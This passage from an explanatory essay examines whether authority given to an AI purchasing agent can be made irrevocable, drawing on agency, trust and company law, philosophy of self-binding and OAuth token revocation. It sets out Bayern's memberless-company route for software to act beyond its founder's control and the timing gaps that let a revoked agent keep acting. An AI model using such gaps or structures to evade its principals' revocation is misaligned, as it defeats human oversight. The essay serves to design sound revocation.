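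The statute has also had effect outside Maryland. *Maryland, Make Room for More Hotel Managers* (Munoz, 2019) describes a dispute over a Times Square hotel that IHG had agreed in 2008 to manage for 40 years. The owner tried to end the contract in 2017, alleging several defaults. Because the contract adopted the Maryland rule, a New York appeal court kept IHG in place until the courts could decide whether it had defaulted.

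Munoz thinks the statute may violate the US Constitution's ban on involuntary servitude, because courts have relied partly on that ban when refusing to enforce contracts for personal services. The objection seems weak here because IHG wanted to keep working, and the party under compulsion was a company that no longer wanted its services. Owners have found a more practical way out in rescission, which undoes the whole contract. Akerman reports that in 2022 a Maryland judge let the owner of a Pittsburgh hotel seek rescission for the manager's serious breaches. The judge did not think the legislature had meant to build "a wall of almost immunity" around hotel managers.

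The statute does not help an AI provider that buys flour. But a short bill was enough to exempt hotel managers from the revocation rule, and AI providers could ask for a similar one.

### Giving away the property instead

Revocation ends someone's authority over things that still belong to the principal, so if the principal has transferred those things, there may be nothing left to revoke. A lease is a transfer for a limited time. Munoz mentions a 2015 case in which a manager who leased part of the property had a sufficient interest to keep its authority. The owners of the hotel on St. John could dismiss Hyatt as manager, but removing a tenant would have been much harder.

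A trust goes further, because the settlor who creates it transfers property to a trustee, who owns it in law but must manage it for the beneficiaries. The trustee must follow the trust deed, not the settlor's latest wishes. In England the settlor cannot take the property back unless the deed reserves a power to do so. The Uniform Trust Code, which most American states have adopted in some form, lets the settlor revoke the trust unless the deed says otherwise. Even if a trust is irrevocable, courts can remove a trustee, and under the English rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property can end the trust.

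A company's shareholders own shares, and the company owns the property. In *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate v Cuninghame* (1906), about 55 percent of the votes at a shareholders' meeting favoured selling the company's business, but the directors thought the sale was a bad idea and refused. The English Court of Appeal held that the directors were not agents of a simple majority of shareholders and did not have to obey it, because the company's constitution gave management to the directors and changing it took a three-quarters majority.

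Even when shareholders cannot dictate a decision, they can usually replace the directors who make it, though this takes longer. British law now lets a simple majority dismiss a director despite any agreement to the contrary, and shareholders in most Delaware companies have a similar power. This safeguard is only available in companies that have shareholders.

### A company with nobody in it

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a company might not need any. His proposal, set out in "The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems" (2015), uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible American form whose owners are called members. Unlike a Delaware corporation, it needs no board of human directors. The steps are as follows:

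1. A person forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal constitution, under which the LLC must take whatever actions a piece of software determines.
3. The person withdraws and leaves the LLC with no members.

The company is already a legal person, so it can own money, make contracts and sue without the software becoming one. Its constitution commits it to doing what the software decides, and nobody is left inside the company with the power to change that constitution.

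But many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, 90 days under the uniform act that Bayern discussed. Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement could override. Matthew Scherer replied in "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues" (2018) that courts should not read LLC statutes as indirectly giving software legal personality. The 90-day rule does seem meant to give a dead owner's heirs time to take over, rather than to let a company run without owners forever. Bayern also suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that each would always have a member, but a sceptical judge might reject that too.

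Lynn LoPucki, in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), thought the technique could work and found that alarming. LoPucki doubted that legislatures would prevent it, because states and countries compete to register companies and a founder can choose the most permissive jurisdiction.

Scherer seems to have the better reading of the statutes, but a court would have to settle the point. Even if Bayern is right, outsiders could still stop such a company, although its founder could not take back the authority she gave it. An LLC usually has to keep a registered agent to receive legal papers, make filings and pay fees, and the state can dissolve it if it doesn't. Its creditors can also sue it.

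### Five arrangements for the bakery

The bakery's present contract contains no loan, trust or special company, so the owner can revoke. The provider might offer different terms next time.

| Arrangement | Who could withdraw the agent's authority? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|
| A clause calls the authority "irrevocable for five years" | The owner, at the risk of paying damages | Nearly certain at common law; New South Wales may differ |
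| The provider takes a share of revenue | The owner | Nearly certain |
| The provider lends money and controls purchasing as security | The owner, once she repays; perhaps sooner | Certain after repayment, doubtful before |
| The software itself is supposed to hold the irrevocable power | The owner | Certain |
| A trust deed names an AI system as decision-maker | A trustee or a court; perhaps the beneficiaries or the settlor | Fairly certain that someone could; less so who |

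The five-year clause would mainly make leaving more expensive. An owner who left after seven months would owe lost profit for the remaining 53 months, or €18,550 at the earlier figure of €350 a month. In New South Wales, the provider might do better by putting the clause in a power of attorney that names the provider, not its software, as the attorney.

A provider paid a share of revenue, say 3 percent of the bakery's sales, is in much the same position as the Oregon bank. Its income depends on how the bakery does, but it owns no part of the business. Any share it has already earned is a debt, and under Lord Sumption's conditions the parties could probably give the provider an irrevocable authority to collect that debt from a particular account. That authority would secure the payment but would not entitle the provider to keep choosing the bakery's flour.

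The case is hard if the provider also lends the bakery €30,000 for a new oven, under a contract that lets the provider sell the oven if the bakery defaults and control all purchasing until the bakery has repaid. The power to sell the oven is clearly a power given as security. The provider would argue that its control of purchasing is security too, because a bakery that overspends on flour cannot repay its loan. The owner would answer that Hunt's power was to sell a ship and keep what he was owed, whereas buying flour raises no money for a lender. She has the better argument, since otherwise any supplier could make its services irrevocable by attaching a small loan. But the Restatement's wording is broad enough that a court could disagree.

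Which company made the loan may also matter. Munoz describes a 1993 California case in which Marriott lost its claim to irrevocable authority because its affiliates, not the managing company, held the relevant interests. A provider that lent through a finance subsidiary could face the same objection, although the Restatement allows a holder to have a power for someone else's benefit. Whatever a court decided, the owner could end the dispute by repaying the loan. If she still owed €24,000, she would have to raise that sum first, rather than break the contract and argue about damages later.

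Software cannot hold such a power, because it has no property to protect and nobody can owe it a debt. A contract that made the software's authority irrevocable for the software's own benefit would therefore have no interest to secure. The provider could hold a valid power and use software to exercise it, but then the provider's interest would determine whether the power was irrevocable. Bayern's company, if a court recognised it, could lend the bakery money and take security like any other lender. Whether software that controls its own cryptographic keys would stop when its authority was revoked is a separate question.

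Suppose the owner puts €200,000 in an irrevocable trust for her children, and the deed says that an AI system will decide how to invest it. The system cannot be the trustee, because it cannot own the money. If the deed names a human trustee, that person probably has to follow the system's choices only as far as a trustee's own duties allow, and could ask a court for permission to stop using it. If the deed names nobody else, a court would normally appoint a trustee, since a trust does not fail merely for lack of one. The children might be able to end the trust once they were all adults, depending on the deed and the jurisdiction. The owner would have the weakest position, because the trustee could refuse her request to switch the system off unless the deed or a local statute gave her a say.

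## Whether people and governments should be able to give up the power to revoke

The common law lets the bakery's owner make her agent's authority irrevocable only to protect someone's separate stake, such as a loan. She might have other reasons to give up the power to revoke. The mill might offer a lower price if she guarantees that the agent will buy there for two years, or she might know that she changes suppliers whenever she is angry. Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether the law should hold people to such choices, mostly using examples about slavery, smoking and savings.

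### The case for letting people bind themselves

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made the story the standard model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). A person who binds himself acts now to make himself more likely to do later what he now prefers. Agreements that bind a person in this way are often called Ulysses contracts.

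Applied to delegation, the argument for enforcing them runs as follows:

1. Some goods are open only to people who can make a commitment that others, or they themselves, can rely on.
2. Nobody relies on a commitment that its maker can withdraw.
3. Competent adults may run their own affairs, which includes making commitments they may come to regret.
4. The law should therefore let a competent adult make a grant of authority irrevocable.

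Giving up the power to change one's mind can also secure a better price. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Now suppose the buyer has made an enforceable bet with someone else that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than he would pay, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

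An agent with instructions that nobody can change in time has the same effect. If the mill could see that the bakery's agent may pay at most €480 a tonne, and that the owner cannot raise the limit before Friday, it would have to accept that price or do without the order. But if the mill's own sales software has an equally rigid minimum of €500, there is no sale, although both businesses wanted one. The tactic can also fail because someone pays to undo the commitment. The seller of the house can offer the other party to the bet a modest sum to call it off, and if only the provider can enforce a promise, somebody can pay the provider to waive it.

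People also bind themselves against their own temptations. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank, then offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a savings account that locked their money away until a date or balance they had picked. The account paid no extra interest, yet 202 people (28.4 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group, even though most people who received the offer had turned it down. Women who were more patient in hypothetical choices about the future than in choices about the present were especially likely to accept, as one would expect of people who foresee temptation.

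So some people want to bind themselves, and they save more when they can, but that does not prove they are better off. John's *When Commitment Fails* reports an experiment with 913 people, also in the Philippines, in which clients chose their own deposit schedule and their own penalty for missing it. Average savings again rose a good deal, but 55 percent of the clients defaulted and lost money. One explanation John offers is that they had set their penalties too low. Such a penalty takes people's money without changing their behaviour, and the €350 a month that the bakery would owe for leaving early could easily do the same.

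People do rely on commitments that the maker can withdraw. Employers train staff who may resign, and many firms have spent money because of a contract backed only by damages. The claim that nobody relies on such commitments is more plausible where damages are a poor substitute for performance, because the loss is hard to prove or whoever made the promise will have no money. It also holds for promises to oneself, since nobody can sue over those. The mill's discount doesn't fit any of these cases very well, because if the bakery stops buying, the mill can work out what the discount cost it and send a bill.

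### The case against

Opponents of irrevocable delegation start from some of the same values:

1. People should be free to make their own choices, partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that the chooser finds the result acceptable.
2. Once a person cannot leave an arrangement, her staying in it is no longer evidence of anything, and she has lost the freedom that justified letting her enter it.
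3. She remains responsible for what she delegates, so she must be able to check it and withdraw it.
4. She will learn things and may come to care about different things, and the law has no good reason to side with her earlier views.
5. Money can usually protect the people who relied on her.
6. The law should therefore make her pay for breaking her promise and leave her power to revoke intact.

The claims about freedom come from John Stuart Mill, who explained in *On Liberty* (1859) why the law refuses to enforce a contract to become a slave. He argued that a person who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide what to do with his life. Mill wrote that freedom cannot require that someone be "free not to be free".

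Mill thought these reasons applied far beyond slavery, but not to everything. He doubted whether any engagement should be wholly beyond retraction "except those that relate to money or money's worth", and a contract for flour falls within that exception. He also held that someone who encourages others to build their plans on her conduct takes on obligations to them, which she may sometimes override but cannot ignore. On Mill's terms, then, the bakery's owner has a fairly weak claim to be free of her contract. A person who gave an agent irrevocable control of her messages, medical appointments and all her money would have a much stronger claim.

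Arthur Kuflik argued in "The Inalienability of Autonomy" (1984) that nobody can acquire a duty to obey someone else in everything, because each person remains responsible for judging whether what they are told to do is wrong. In *Computers in Control* (1999), he extended this argument to machines. He held that people can reasonably defer to a computer that is more reliable than they are, but cannot give up "background-oversight" responsibility. They must check, at least from time to time, whether the computer is doing what they authorised, and be ready to revoke its authority if it is not.

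Kuflik's argument rules out handing over a decision forever, but not obviously a two-year grant with a review every six months and an exit if the agent performs badly. It supports a right to revoke more strongly when the agent malfunctions than when the owner simply no longer likes the arrangement.

The more useful argument for her is in Bagchi (2018), *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*. Aditi Bagchi, a contract theorist, thinks that people who keep thinking will keep revising what they value, and that this is good. Some people prefer steady commitments and others do not, and she thinks a liberal state should not use contract law to favour those who do. Dori Kimel, whose work Bagchi discusses, had suggested that promisors can protect themselves by hedging, for instance by promising only to try. Bagchi replies that the earlier self decides whether to hedge, and a person who has no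 doubts when promising will not bother.

She does not conclude that people may walk away for free. Contract law leaves room for second thoughts through rules such as the duty to limit one's losses and the possibility of bankruptcy, though judges mostly adopted these rules for other reasons. Damages also tend to fall short of the real loss. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a provider that spent €4,000 on lawyers to recover €5,950 from the bakery would keep €1,950. Such limits may frustrate providers, but they make it affordable to change one's mind.

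Much depends on whether a later wish deserves more respect than an earlier one, and there is no general answer. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, recalled a film of *Moby Dick* in which three sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to close the wound. Ahab begs them to stop, knowing exactly what is at stake, yet almost everyone thinks the sailors were right to ignore him. Schelling doubted, however, that one self is always the authentic one, and he saw several dangers in having the law enforce vows that people make against themselves: the wrong self may be the first to make a binding vow, the facts may change, as when a man who has sworn off cigarettes learns that he is dying of something else, or an unforeseen emergency may arise.

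He worried most about coercion. Once binding commitments are available, employers, judges and spouses can demand them. This seems to me the best reason for courts to refuse to enforce an "irrevocable" clause in the bakery's contract. If courts upheld such clauses, every provider would put one in its standard terms, and an owner who wanted a purchasing agent would have to sign. The argument that adults should be free to bind themselves would not apply to her, because she would have clicked "accept" without really choosing to be bound.

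### The nobleman and his wife

*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) retells a case invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit that challenges both sides. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses.

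Parfit approved of her refusal. In his view, being the same person over time consists in links of memory, intention and character. If these links weaken enough, it makes sense to speak of a later self. The wife made her promise to the young man, and only he could release her from it, but he is no longer there.

Beck objects that dividing people into selves proves too much and doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail. If the older man is a different self, the young one had no right to give away his inheritance, any more than he could give away a neighbour's. Twenty years will also have changed the wife, who may no longer be bound by what her younger self promised. And the husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories and habits, so he presumably keeps some right to release her from the promise.

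Suppose, then, that he is one man who has changed his mind. His story supports the usual argument for binding commitments less than it first appears to, because nobody has told the peasants about the document, so they have not relied on it. If they had heard about it and borrowed money for ploughs, they would have a claim of the kind Mill described.

The arguments against letting people give up the power to revoke do no better here. The nobleman loses land but keeps his liberty, so Mill's point about slavery barely applies to him, and nobody is managing his affairs whom he needs to oversee. Bagchi's concern that people may revise their values does apply, but people are allowed to leave their later selves poorer. If the young man had already owned the estates, he could have given them away immediately, and few people would say he had wronged his older self.

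A document that let his wife run all his estates as she saw fit for the rest of his life would be harder to defend, because he would be living with new decisions every week that he had not made at any age. The bakery's arrangement is closer to this, since a purchasing agent that nobody can dismiss keeps making new decisions. Signing for next month's flour is a single decision, like giving away the land.

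### When the delegate is an AI agent

The nobleman knew his wife, but the bakery's owner may not know what she would be binding herself to, because the provider can replace the model behind the agent while keeping the product's name. The provider can also change the agent's standing instructions or tools. The owner may have tried the agent for a month before signing, and by the eighth month a different, cheaper model may be choosing the flour. A human agent would normally need her permission to hand the job to a colleague. The principle that adults may bind themselves to what they have chosen does not support binding them to a replacement.

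One reply is that the contract could fix the version for the full term or release the owner if the version changes.

The parties could fix the version, but the provider would then have to keep an old model running for two years, perhaps for a handful of customers, and the bakery would be stuck with that model's faults. Even a frozen model might not behave as it did at the start, since its instructions, the suppliers' portals and the market would all keep changing. With a release clause, an owner whose provider updates the model every three months could leave at each update, so the authority would be revocable in practice.

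A compromise would release the owner only if the agent's behaviour changed enough to matter, and the parties would need a way to measure that. They could keep a record of 100 past purchasing decisions and run the old and new versions of the agent on them. If the new version picked a different product or supplier in more than ten cases, the owner could leave. They should also run the old version twice, because a model can give different answers to the same question, and the two runs might differ in six cases. The test would catch a switch to cheaper flour but miss any change that the past orders didn't involve. It is useless if the provider doesn't tell her about a new version. The reply therefore works for a provider that discloses its changes and submits to the test, though the testing is a lot of work for a contract worth €500 a month.

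AI agents also change the argument in the other direction, because they make it easier for people to bind themselves. Schelling pointed out that if he vowed to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, nobody would have an interest in enforcing the vow, and the state could do it only by paying people to inform on him. An agent that controls its owner's payments can enforce a commitment about them without informers. While calm, the owner could instruct it to refuse any change of supplier for 48 hours after a complaint.

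The agent would then have to judge why the owner wanted to revoke its authority. Ulysses' crew had wax in their ears and only had to follow a simple order, but the agent would have to tell whether she was angry about the taste of the bread or had found glass in the flour. If it mistook the second case for the first, it would disregard her instruction when she most needed it to obey. She could usually still bypass the agent by calling the bank, but not if the rule were in code that nobody could alter.

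### Delays, guardians and conditions

Between full revocability and none, the owner could agree to terms that make it harder to take authority back without making it impossible.

A delay is the simplest option. The contract might provide that a revocation takes effect 14 days after she gives notice. At the permitted €20,000 a month, the agent could spend about €9,300 in that time, which is a lot to risk for protection against her own temper. If temper is the concern, the agent could stop ordering at once and its authority could end after a week unless she changed her mind. That would not satisfy a mill that had scheduled production around her orders and needs them to continue for a while. A delay should not apply in an emergency, such as when the owner suspects fraud or a security breach.

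It may be better to put the delay before a grant becomes irrevocable. Schelling mentioned the possibility of requiring people to ratify a contract three times, at set intervals, before it binds them. The owner would have to wait a few weeks for an irrevocable grant, but could use an ordinary revocable one in the meantime.

She could instead need the consent of a trusted person, such as the bakery's accountant, as the nobleman needed his wife's. An accountant can listen to reasons, which a fixed delay doesn't allow, but the parties have to choose the person carefully and plan for problems. The accountant might be on holiday that Monday, might take a commission from the provider, or after ten years may remember the original purpose no better than the owner does. The nobleman also gave his wife a bad instruction, which was to refuse whatever he said. He should have told her to refuse if he merely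 wanted the money, and to agree if the peasants had all emigrated.

The parties can also list conditions that reopen the grant. According to Ashraf and colleagues, clients with the Philippine savings accounts could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if they brought documents to prove it. The bakery's list might include two consecutive deliveries below an agreed quality, a price rise of more than 10 percent, and a new model that fails the test described above. Lists like this work well for foreseeable problems. They need a general clause to cover problems no one foresaw, and the commitment becomes less reliable as that clause gets broader.

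Of these, conditions that reopen the grant seem most useful for a business, with a short delay for disputes about taste and none for suspected fraud. A guardian makes more sense for a person who expects to lose her judgement at times, and psychiatry has some experience with such arrangements.

### Advance directives in psychiatry

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person who is well sets out how she wants to be treated in a later crisis. Some directives contain a Ulysses clause, which authorises doctors to admit or treat her even if she refuses at the time. The idea was a proposal when Schelling wrote about it in 1982, and he cited Rebecca Dresser's legal analysis of how it might conflict with constitutional rights. The Netherlands has legislated for such clauses since 2008.

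In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82 percent of 565 people with bipolar disorder endorsed directives that would bind them in this way. But few patients write any directive without help. In an American trial of 469 patients by Jeffrey Swanson and colleagues (2006), 61 percent of those offered a session with a facilitator completed a directive, compared with 3 percent of the others.

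Evidence on whether advance plans for psychiatric care reduce compulsory admissions is mixed. In a study of 569 people in England, Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) tested crisis plans that patients and clinicians had agreed on together. Of the people with a plan, 18 percent were admitted compulsorily, compared with 20 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. In a study of 394 patients in France, Aurélie Tinland and colleagues (2022) had peer workers, people with their own experience of mental illness, help one group write directives. Over a year, 27 percent of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of the control group.

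Neither trial tested irrevocability. The patients wrote down what they wanted and talked it through with somebody, and the improvement in the French trial may well have come from that. The bakery's owner could get the same benefit by writing down, when she signs, why she wants the agent and what would make her give it up.

A Ulysses clause in psychiatry is also narrow. It applies when someone other than the patient finds that she has lost the capacity to decide, it lasts for one episode, and she can rewrite it when she recovers. On that Monday at 10:00 the bakery's owner is annoyed, but she has not lost her capacity, and the flour really is worse. A contract that let the provider treat her annoyance as a loss of capacity would let it decide a dispute in which it has a stake.

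### Governments that bind their successors

A government that gives up the power to revoke mostly binds other people. Elster came to think that his comparison with Ulysses misled readers about constitutions, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he adopted a Norwegian historian's remark that people in politics try to bind others and never themselves. Beck complained about the nobleman that one self cannot sign away what belongs to another. This is literally true of legislatures, since many voters in the last year of a 20-year contract were children when the government signed it.

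Under the reserved powers doctrine in American law, a legislature cannot contract away its essential powers. The classic case is *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). In 1867 the Mississippi legislature gave a company a 25-year charter to run a lottery in return for $5,000, another $1,000 a year and a small share of ticket sales. The state then adopted a new constitution that banned lotteries, and in 1870 the legislature made running one a crime. The company kept running the lottery and relied on the clause of the US Constitution that forbids states to impair contracts.

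The Supreme Court ruled against the company. Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that "no legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals". He reasoned that the people entrust the power to govern to their government, which cannot give any part of it away. The company therefore had only a permit, which the state could withdraw.

Some public promises are harder to revoke. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court stopped New Jersey from repealing a promise to investors in port bonds, partly because a promise about money does not surrender an essential government power the way a promise about public health does. Without a distinction like this, states would struggle to borrow.

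The US government can be liable for breach of contract when it changes the law, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones. In return, the buyers could count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill towards the capital that the law required them to hold. Congress ended this treatment in 1989. Three institutions sued, including two that regulators had seized for having too little capital, and the Court ruled in their favor. Justice David Souter reasoned in the lead opinion that Congress had remained free to change the rules, because the government had promised only to bear the cost if Congress did so. One of the three, Glendale Federal, eventually recovered about $381 million.

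*Winstar* therefore leaves a government in roughly the position of the bakery's owner, able to take its decision back but liable for damages.

Suppose a state signs a 15-year contract for an AI supplier's system to decide who qualifies for disability benefits. After three years, the legislature wants caseworkers to decide again. A court following *Stone* would probably allow the change, since deciding who receives public support is part of governing. But the older cases mostly concern health, safety and morals, and the supplier could argue that this is only a contract for services. If the state does switch back and the contract has no early exit, the supplier could claim its lost profit, as in *Winstar*. If that profit is $10 million a year, the claim for the remaining 12 years would be $120 million before any discount for early payment.

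Souter's reasoning works for a government that can afford to pay. A poorer one might keep a system its legislators no longer want because leaving would cost more than the year's budget for benefits. The contract would then have the effect that *Stone* forbids, even without an explicit promise not to govern. The doctrine distinguishes between promising not to use a governing power and promising to pay damages for using it, but this distinction is less useful when the damages are so large that they effectively prevent the government from acting.

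Replacing the model is also more troubling at the agency than at the bakery. If the supplier can change the system that decides and the agency cannot refuse the change, officials have handed over the content of the decisions as well as the work of making them. Waite's idea of a trust and Kuflik's background oversight both support the view that officials may use the system only if someone who answers to the public can check each new version and reject it.

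Even then, legal power would not be enough. Mill wrote that the Russian Tsar could send any of his officials to Siberia but could not govern without them, because they could veto his decrees by not carrying them out. A state that dismissed its caseworkers in the first year of the contract would depend on its supplier by the third year as much as the Tsar depended on his officials, even if the courts upheld its right to take the decisions back.

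## How software withdraws an agent's permissions

Telling the provider that the agent no longer acts for the bakery may end the agent's legal authority, but the bank's computers will keep accepting the agent's payments until somebody changes what they accept. If the owner presses a "Revoke" button on the provider's website, how soon the agent loses access depends on what kind of credential it holds and how often the bank checks that credential.

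### What the button does

Many services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets customers give software access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. For example, a customer logs in to her bank and approves an agent. The bank's authorization server, which issues credentials, then gives the agent an access token and a refresh token. The agent sends the access token with every request. When that token expires, the agent uses the longer-lived refresh token to get a new one.

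Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, added a standard way to cancel these tokens. At the bakery it would work as follows:

1. The provider's software sends the refresh token to the bank's authorization server and asks the server to cancel it.
2. The server checks that the request comes from the software to which it issued the token.
3. The server cancels the refresh token, so the agent cannot get any new access tokens.
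4. The server should also cancel the access tokens it has already issued under the same approval.
5. The server replies that the request succeeded, although some of the bank's other computers may not have heard about it yet.

Step 4 is the weak step because the standard requires a server to be able to cancel refresh tokens but only recommends that it be able to cancel access tokens. At a bank that does the minimum, the agent can keep paying until its current access token expires. The reply in step 5 does not confirm that the server cancelled a working token, because the server sends the same reply when the token it received was already invalid. If the provider sent the wrong string of characters by mistake, the owner might well still see a green tick. If the server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the provider's software must assume that the token still exists and try again later.

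The button also depends on the provider. An owner who suspects the provider of a secret deal with the mill would do better to remove the agent in the bank's own settings, if the bank offers that, and then at every other service the agent uses. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) is a draft standard that would let a single request cancel all of a user's tokens at one authorization server. It would help a company whose applications all share a login system more than it would help the bakery, because the bank and the mill each run their own.

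The owner should not delete the agent's account, because she needs its records to find the 242 suppliers she may have to notify. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between suspending, retiring and deleting an agent, and recommends keeping a retired agent's records. It also lists events that should trigger revocation, including a leaked credential and a change of model.

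### Checking a token or trusting it

To cut off an access token at once, the bank's payment system has to detect that the token has been cancelled. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two designs. In one, the token is only a reference number, and the payment system checks its permissions with the authorization server each time the agent uses it, so a cancelled token fails at its next use. In the other, a self-contained token carries the permissions, the expiry time and a digital signature, so the payment system can check it without contacting the server. This is quicker, but a valid signature proves only that the bank once granted the permission.

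Revoking a token that the receiver checks entirely offline is "extremely hard or even impossible", according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). Engineers often make such tokens expire quickly instead. *FirecREST v2* (2025) describes a programming interface for supercomputers whose designers gave up the ability to revoke issued tokens, which avoided a network request for every check, and relied on very short lifetimes to limit the harm. The capability-token paper mostly favours online checks, on the ground that networks are nearly always available, but it also suggests five-minute tokens for designers who want to do without a central service.

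A short-lived token that the agent must keep renewing works like a lease, and it is safer than an ordinary cancellation when a message gets lost. A cancellation must reach every computer that might accept the token, and any computer it doesn't reach will keep letting the agent in. A lease expires unless the authorization server renews it, so the owner needs to notify only that server. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, also mention credentials that lapse if the system controlling the agent stops sending a regular signal, or heartbeat.

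### How much the agent can still do

The time during which an agent can still use withdrawn access is its exposure window. Three delays add up to it:

exposure window = token lifetime remaining + propagation delay + life of cached approvals

Propagation delay is the time a cancellation takes to reach the computers that need it. A cached approval is a recent "yes" that a service remembers so that it need not ask again. The most the agent can do in the window is then:

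worst-case actions = actions per hour × exposure window in hours

Suppose tokens last five minutes, a revocation takes one minute to reach every server, and the payment system caches each approval for two minutes. The owner revokes the agent's permission at 10:00. Just before 10:01, a server that has not yet received the revocation renews the agent's token until 10:06. Just before 10:06, the payment system checks the token for the last time and caches the approval until 10:08. The agent can therefore keep using the payment system for almost eight minutes after the revocation, even though each token lasts only five.

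For an agent that takes 120 actions an hour, or one every 30 seconds, the figures are:

| Token lifetime | Most actions if there is no other delay | Most actions with three minutes of other delays |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 120 | 126 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 16 |

These are upper limits. If the owner revokes at a random point in the token's life, about half the lifetime remains on average, enough for 60 actions with a 60-minute token or 5 with a 5-minute one. The other delays hardly matter with the 60-minute token, but they add 60 percent to the window of the 5-minute one. A bank that shortens its tokens therefore has to check its caches too.

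If the service checks the agent's status often enough, the token's lifetime no longer affects how long the agent can keep acting after a revocation. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a program that checks an agent's requests before carrying them out and polls for new revocations every five seconds. In tests, it began refusing all requests an average of 2.6 seconds after a revocation, and 5.2 seconds at most. The bakery's agent could complete at most one action in that time.

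A bank could also limit a credential by number of actions rather than by time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulates an agent that performs 100 operations per unit of time. After a revocation, the agent performed 6,000 more operations when its credential lasted 60 units, 2,400 when it checked the credential's status every 23 units, and 500 when the authority sent out a cancellation that took 5 units to arrive. With a credential good for only 50 operations, it stopped after 50. The results matched the formulas exactly, as expected, because the agent worked at a constant rate and the simulator followed the same rules. They confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence of how real systems behave.

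Parakhin's 50-action limit suits a very fast agent. At the bakery's pace, 50 actions would take 25 minutes, so a five-minute token would be safer. An idle agent could also keep its unused actions for months. It makes sense to set both an action limit and a time limit, and let the credential expire when either is reached.

Counting actions doesn't measure damage. Sixteen requests for quotes cost the bakery nothing, while a single order could use up what is left of the month's €20,000. The owner also needs the bank to set a spending limit for each payment and for the month.

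### Measured delays

Revocation can take longer to propagate than customers would guess. Researchers at the security company Aikido deleted API keys, the strings of characters that identify a program to a service, for Google's cloud services and kept sending requests with them. According to SC Media, the keys took 16 minutes on average to stop working, and 23 minutes in the slowest case, although Google's control panel indicated that deletion was immediate. An agent taking 120 actions an hour could take 32 more actions after deletion in the average case and 46 in the slowest.

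The delay came from a design in which changes spread gradually across Google's servers. An agent, or a thief, could keep trying until a request reached a server that had not yet received the change. The delay does not seem technically necessary. Earlier research found a delay of about four seconds at Amazon's cloud service, though even that was long enough for someone to use a deleted key to create a new one. Google cuts off other kinds of key much faster, in about five seconds for one type and a minute for another, according to daily.dev's summary of the tests. The summary also reports that the tests included only ten trials and that Google declined to treat the delay as a flaw to fix.

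These tests measure the delay from the moment somebody deletes the key. An organisation loses more time before that, while its staff notice a problem, decide what to do and find every credential the agent holds. The bakery's owner acted only after two bad deliveries, by which time far more than 16 minutes had passed.

### When the network fails

Suppose the connection between the bank's payment system and its authorization server goes down at 9:59, and at 10:03 the agent tries to pay the mill. The payment system has received no cancellation, either because the owner has not revoked the agent's access or because she has and the message cannot get through. The system cannot distinguish these cases, so it must treat them the same way. It can refuse the payment and risk blocking valid work, or accept it and risk acting on authority she has withdrawn. Better software cannot remove this choice,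 because the information needed to make it is on the other side of the broken connection.

A system that can't check an agent's permissions fails closed if it refuses the agent's requests and fails open if it allows them. A cache combines the two. The *Sovereign Execution Broker* kept using its last information until that expired and then refused everything, as it did in all 1,000 test cases with a broken connection. A lease has the same effect, because the agent can keep working until it expires. With a five-minute lease, a 20-minute failure stops an honest agent for at least 15 minutes. With a 60-minute lease, the agent might work through the failure uninterrupted, but so might an agent whose authority the owner had just withdrawn.

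The right policy depends on which mistake is worse. The bakery can probably survive a payment that arrives an hour late, so the bank should fail closed. A portal that only shows the mill's prices could fail open without much harm. If a driver needs a code from the agent to collect the bread at 4 a.m., the owner might accept some risk of honouring old authority to make sure the bread goes out.

### An intermediary the owner can remove

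The owner can avoid much of the trouble with tokens by never giving the agent the real credential. Designers of capability systems have long used this approach. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. To keep one revocable, the owner puts a small forwarding program in between:

1. The forwarder holds the bank credential, and the agent receives only a capability to use the forwarder.
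2. The agent sends each payment request to the forwarder, which passes it on to the bank.
3. To revoke, the owner switches off the forwarder. The agent still has its capability, but it now leads nowhere.

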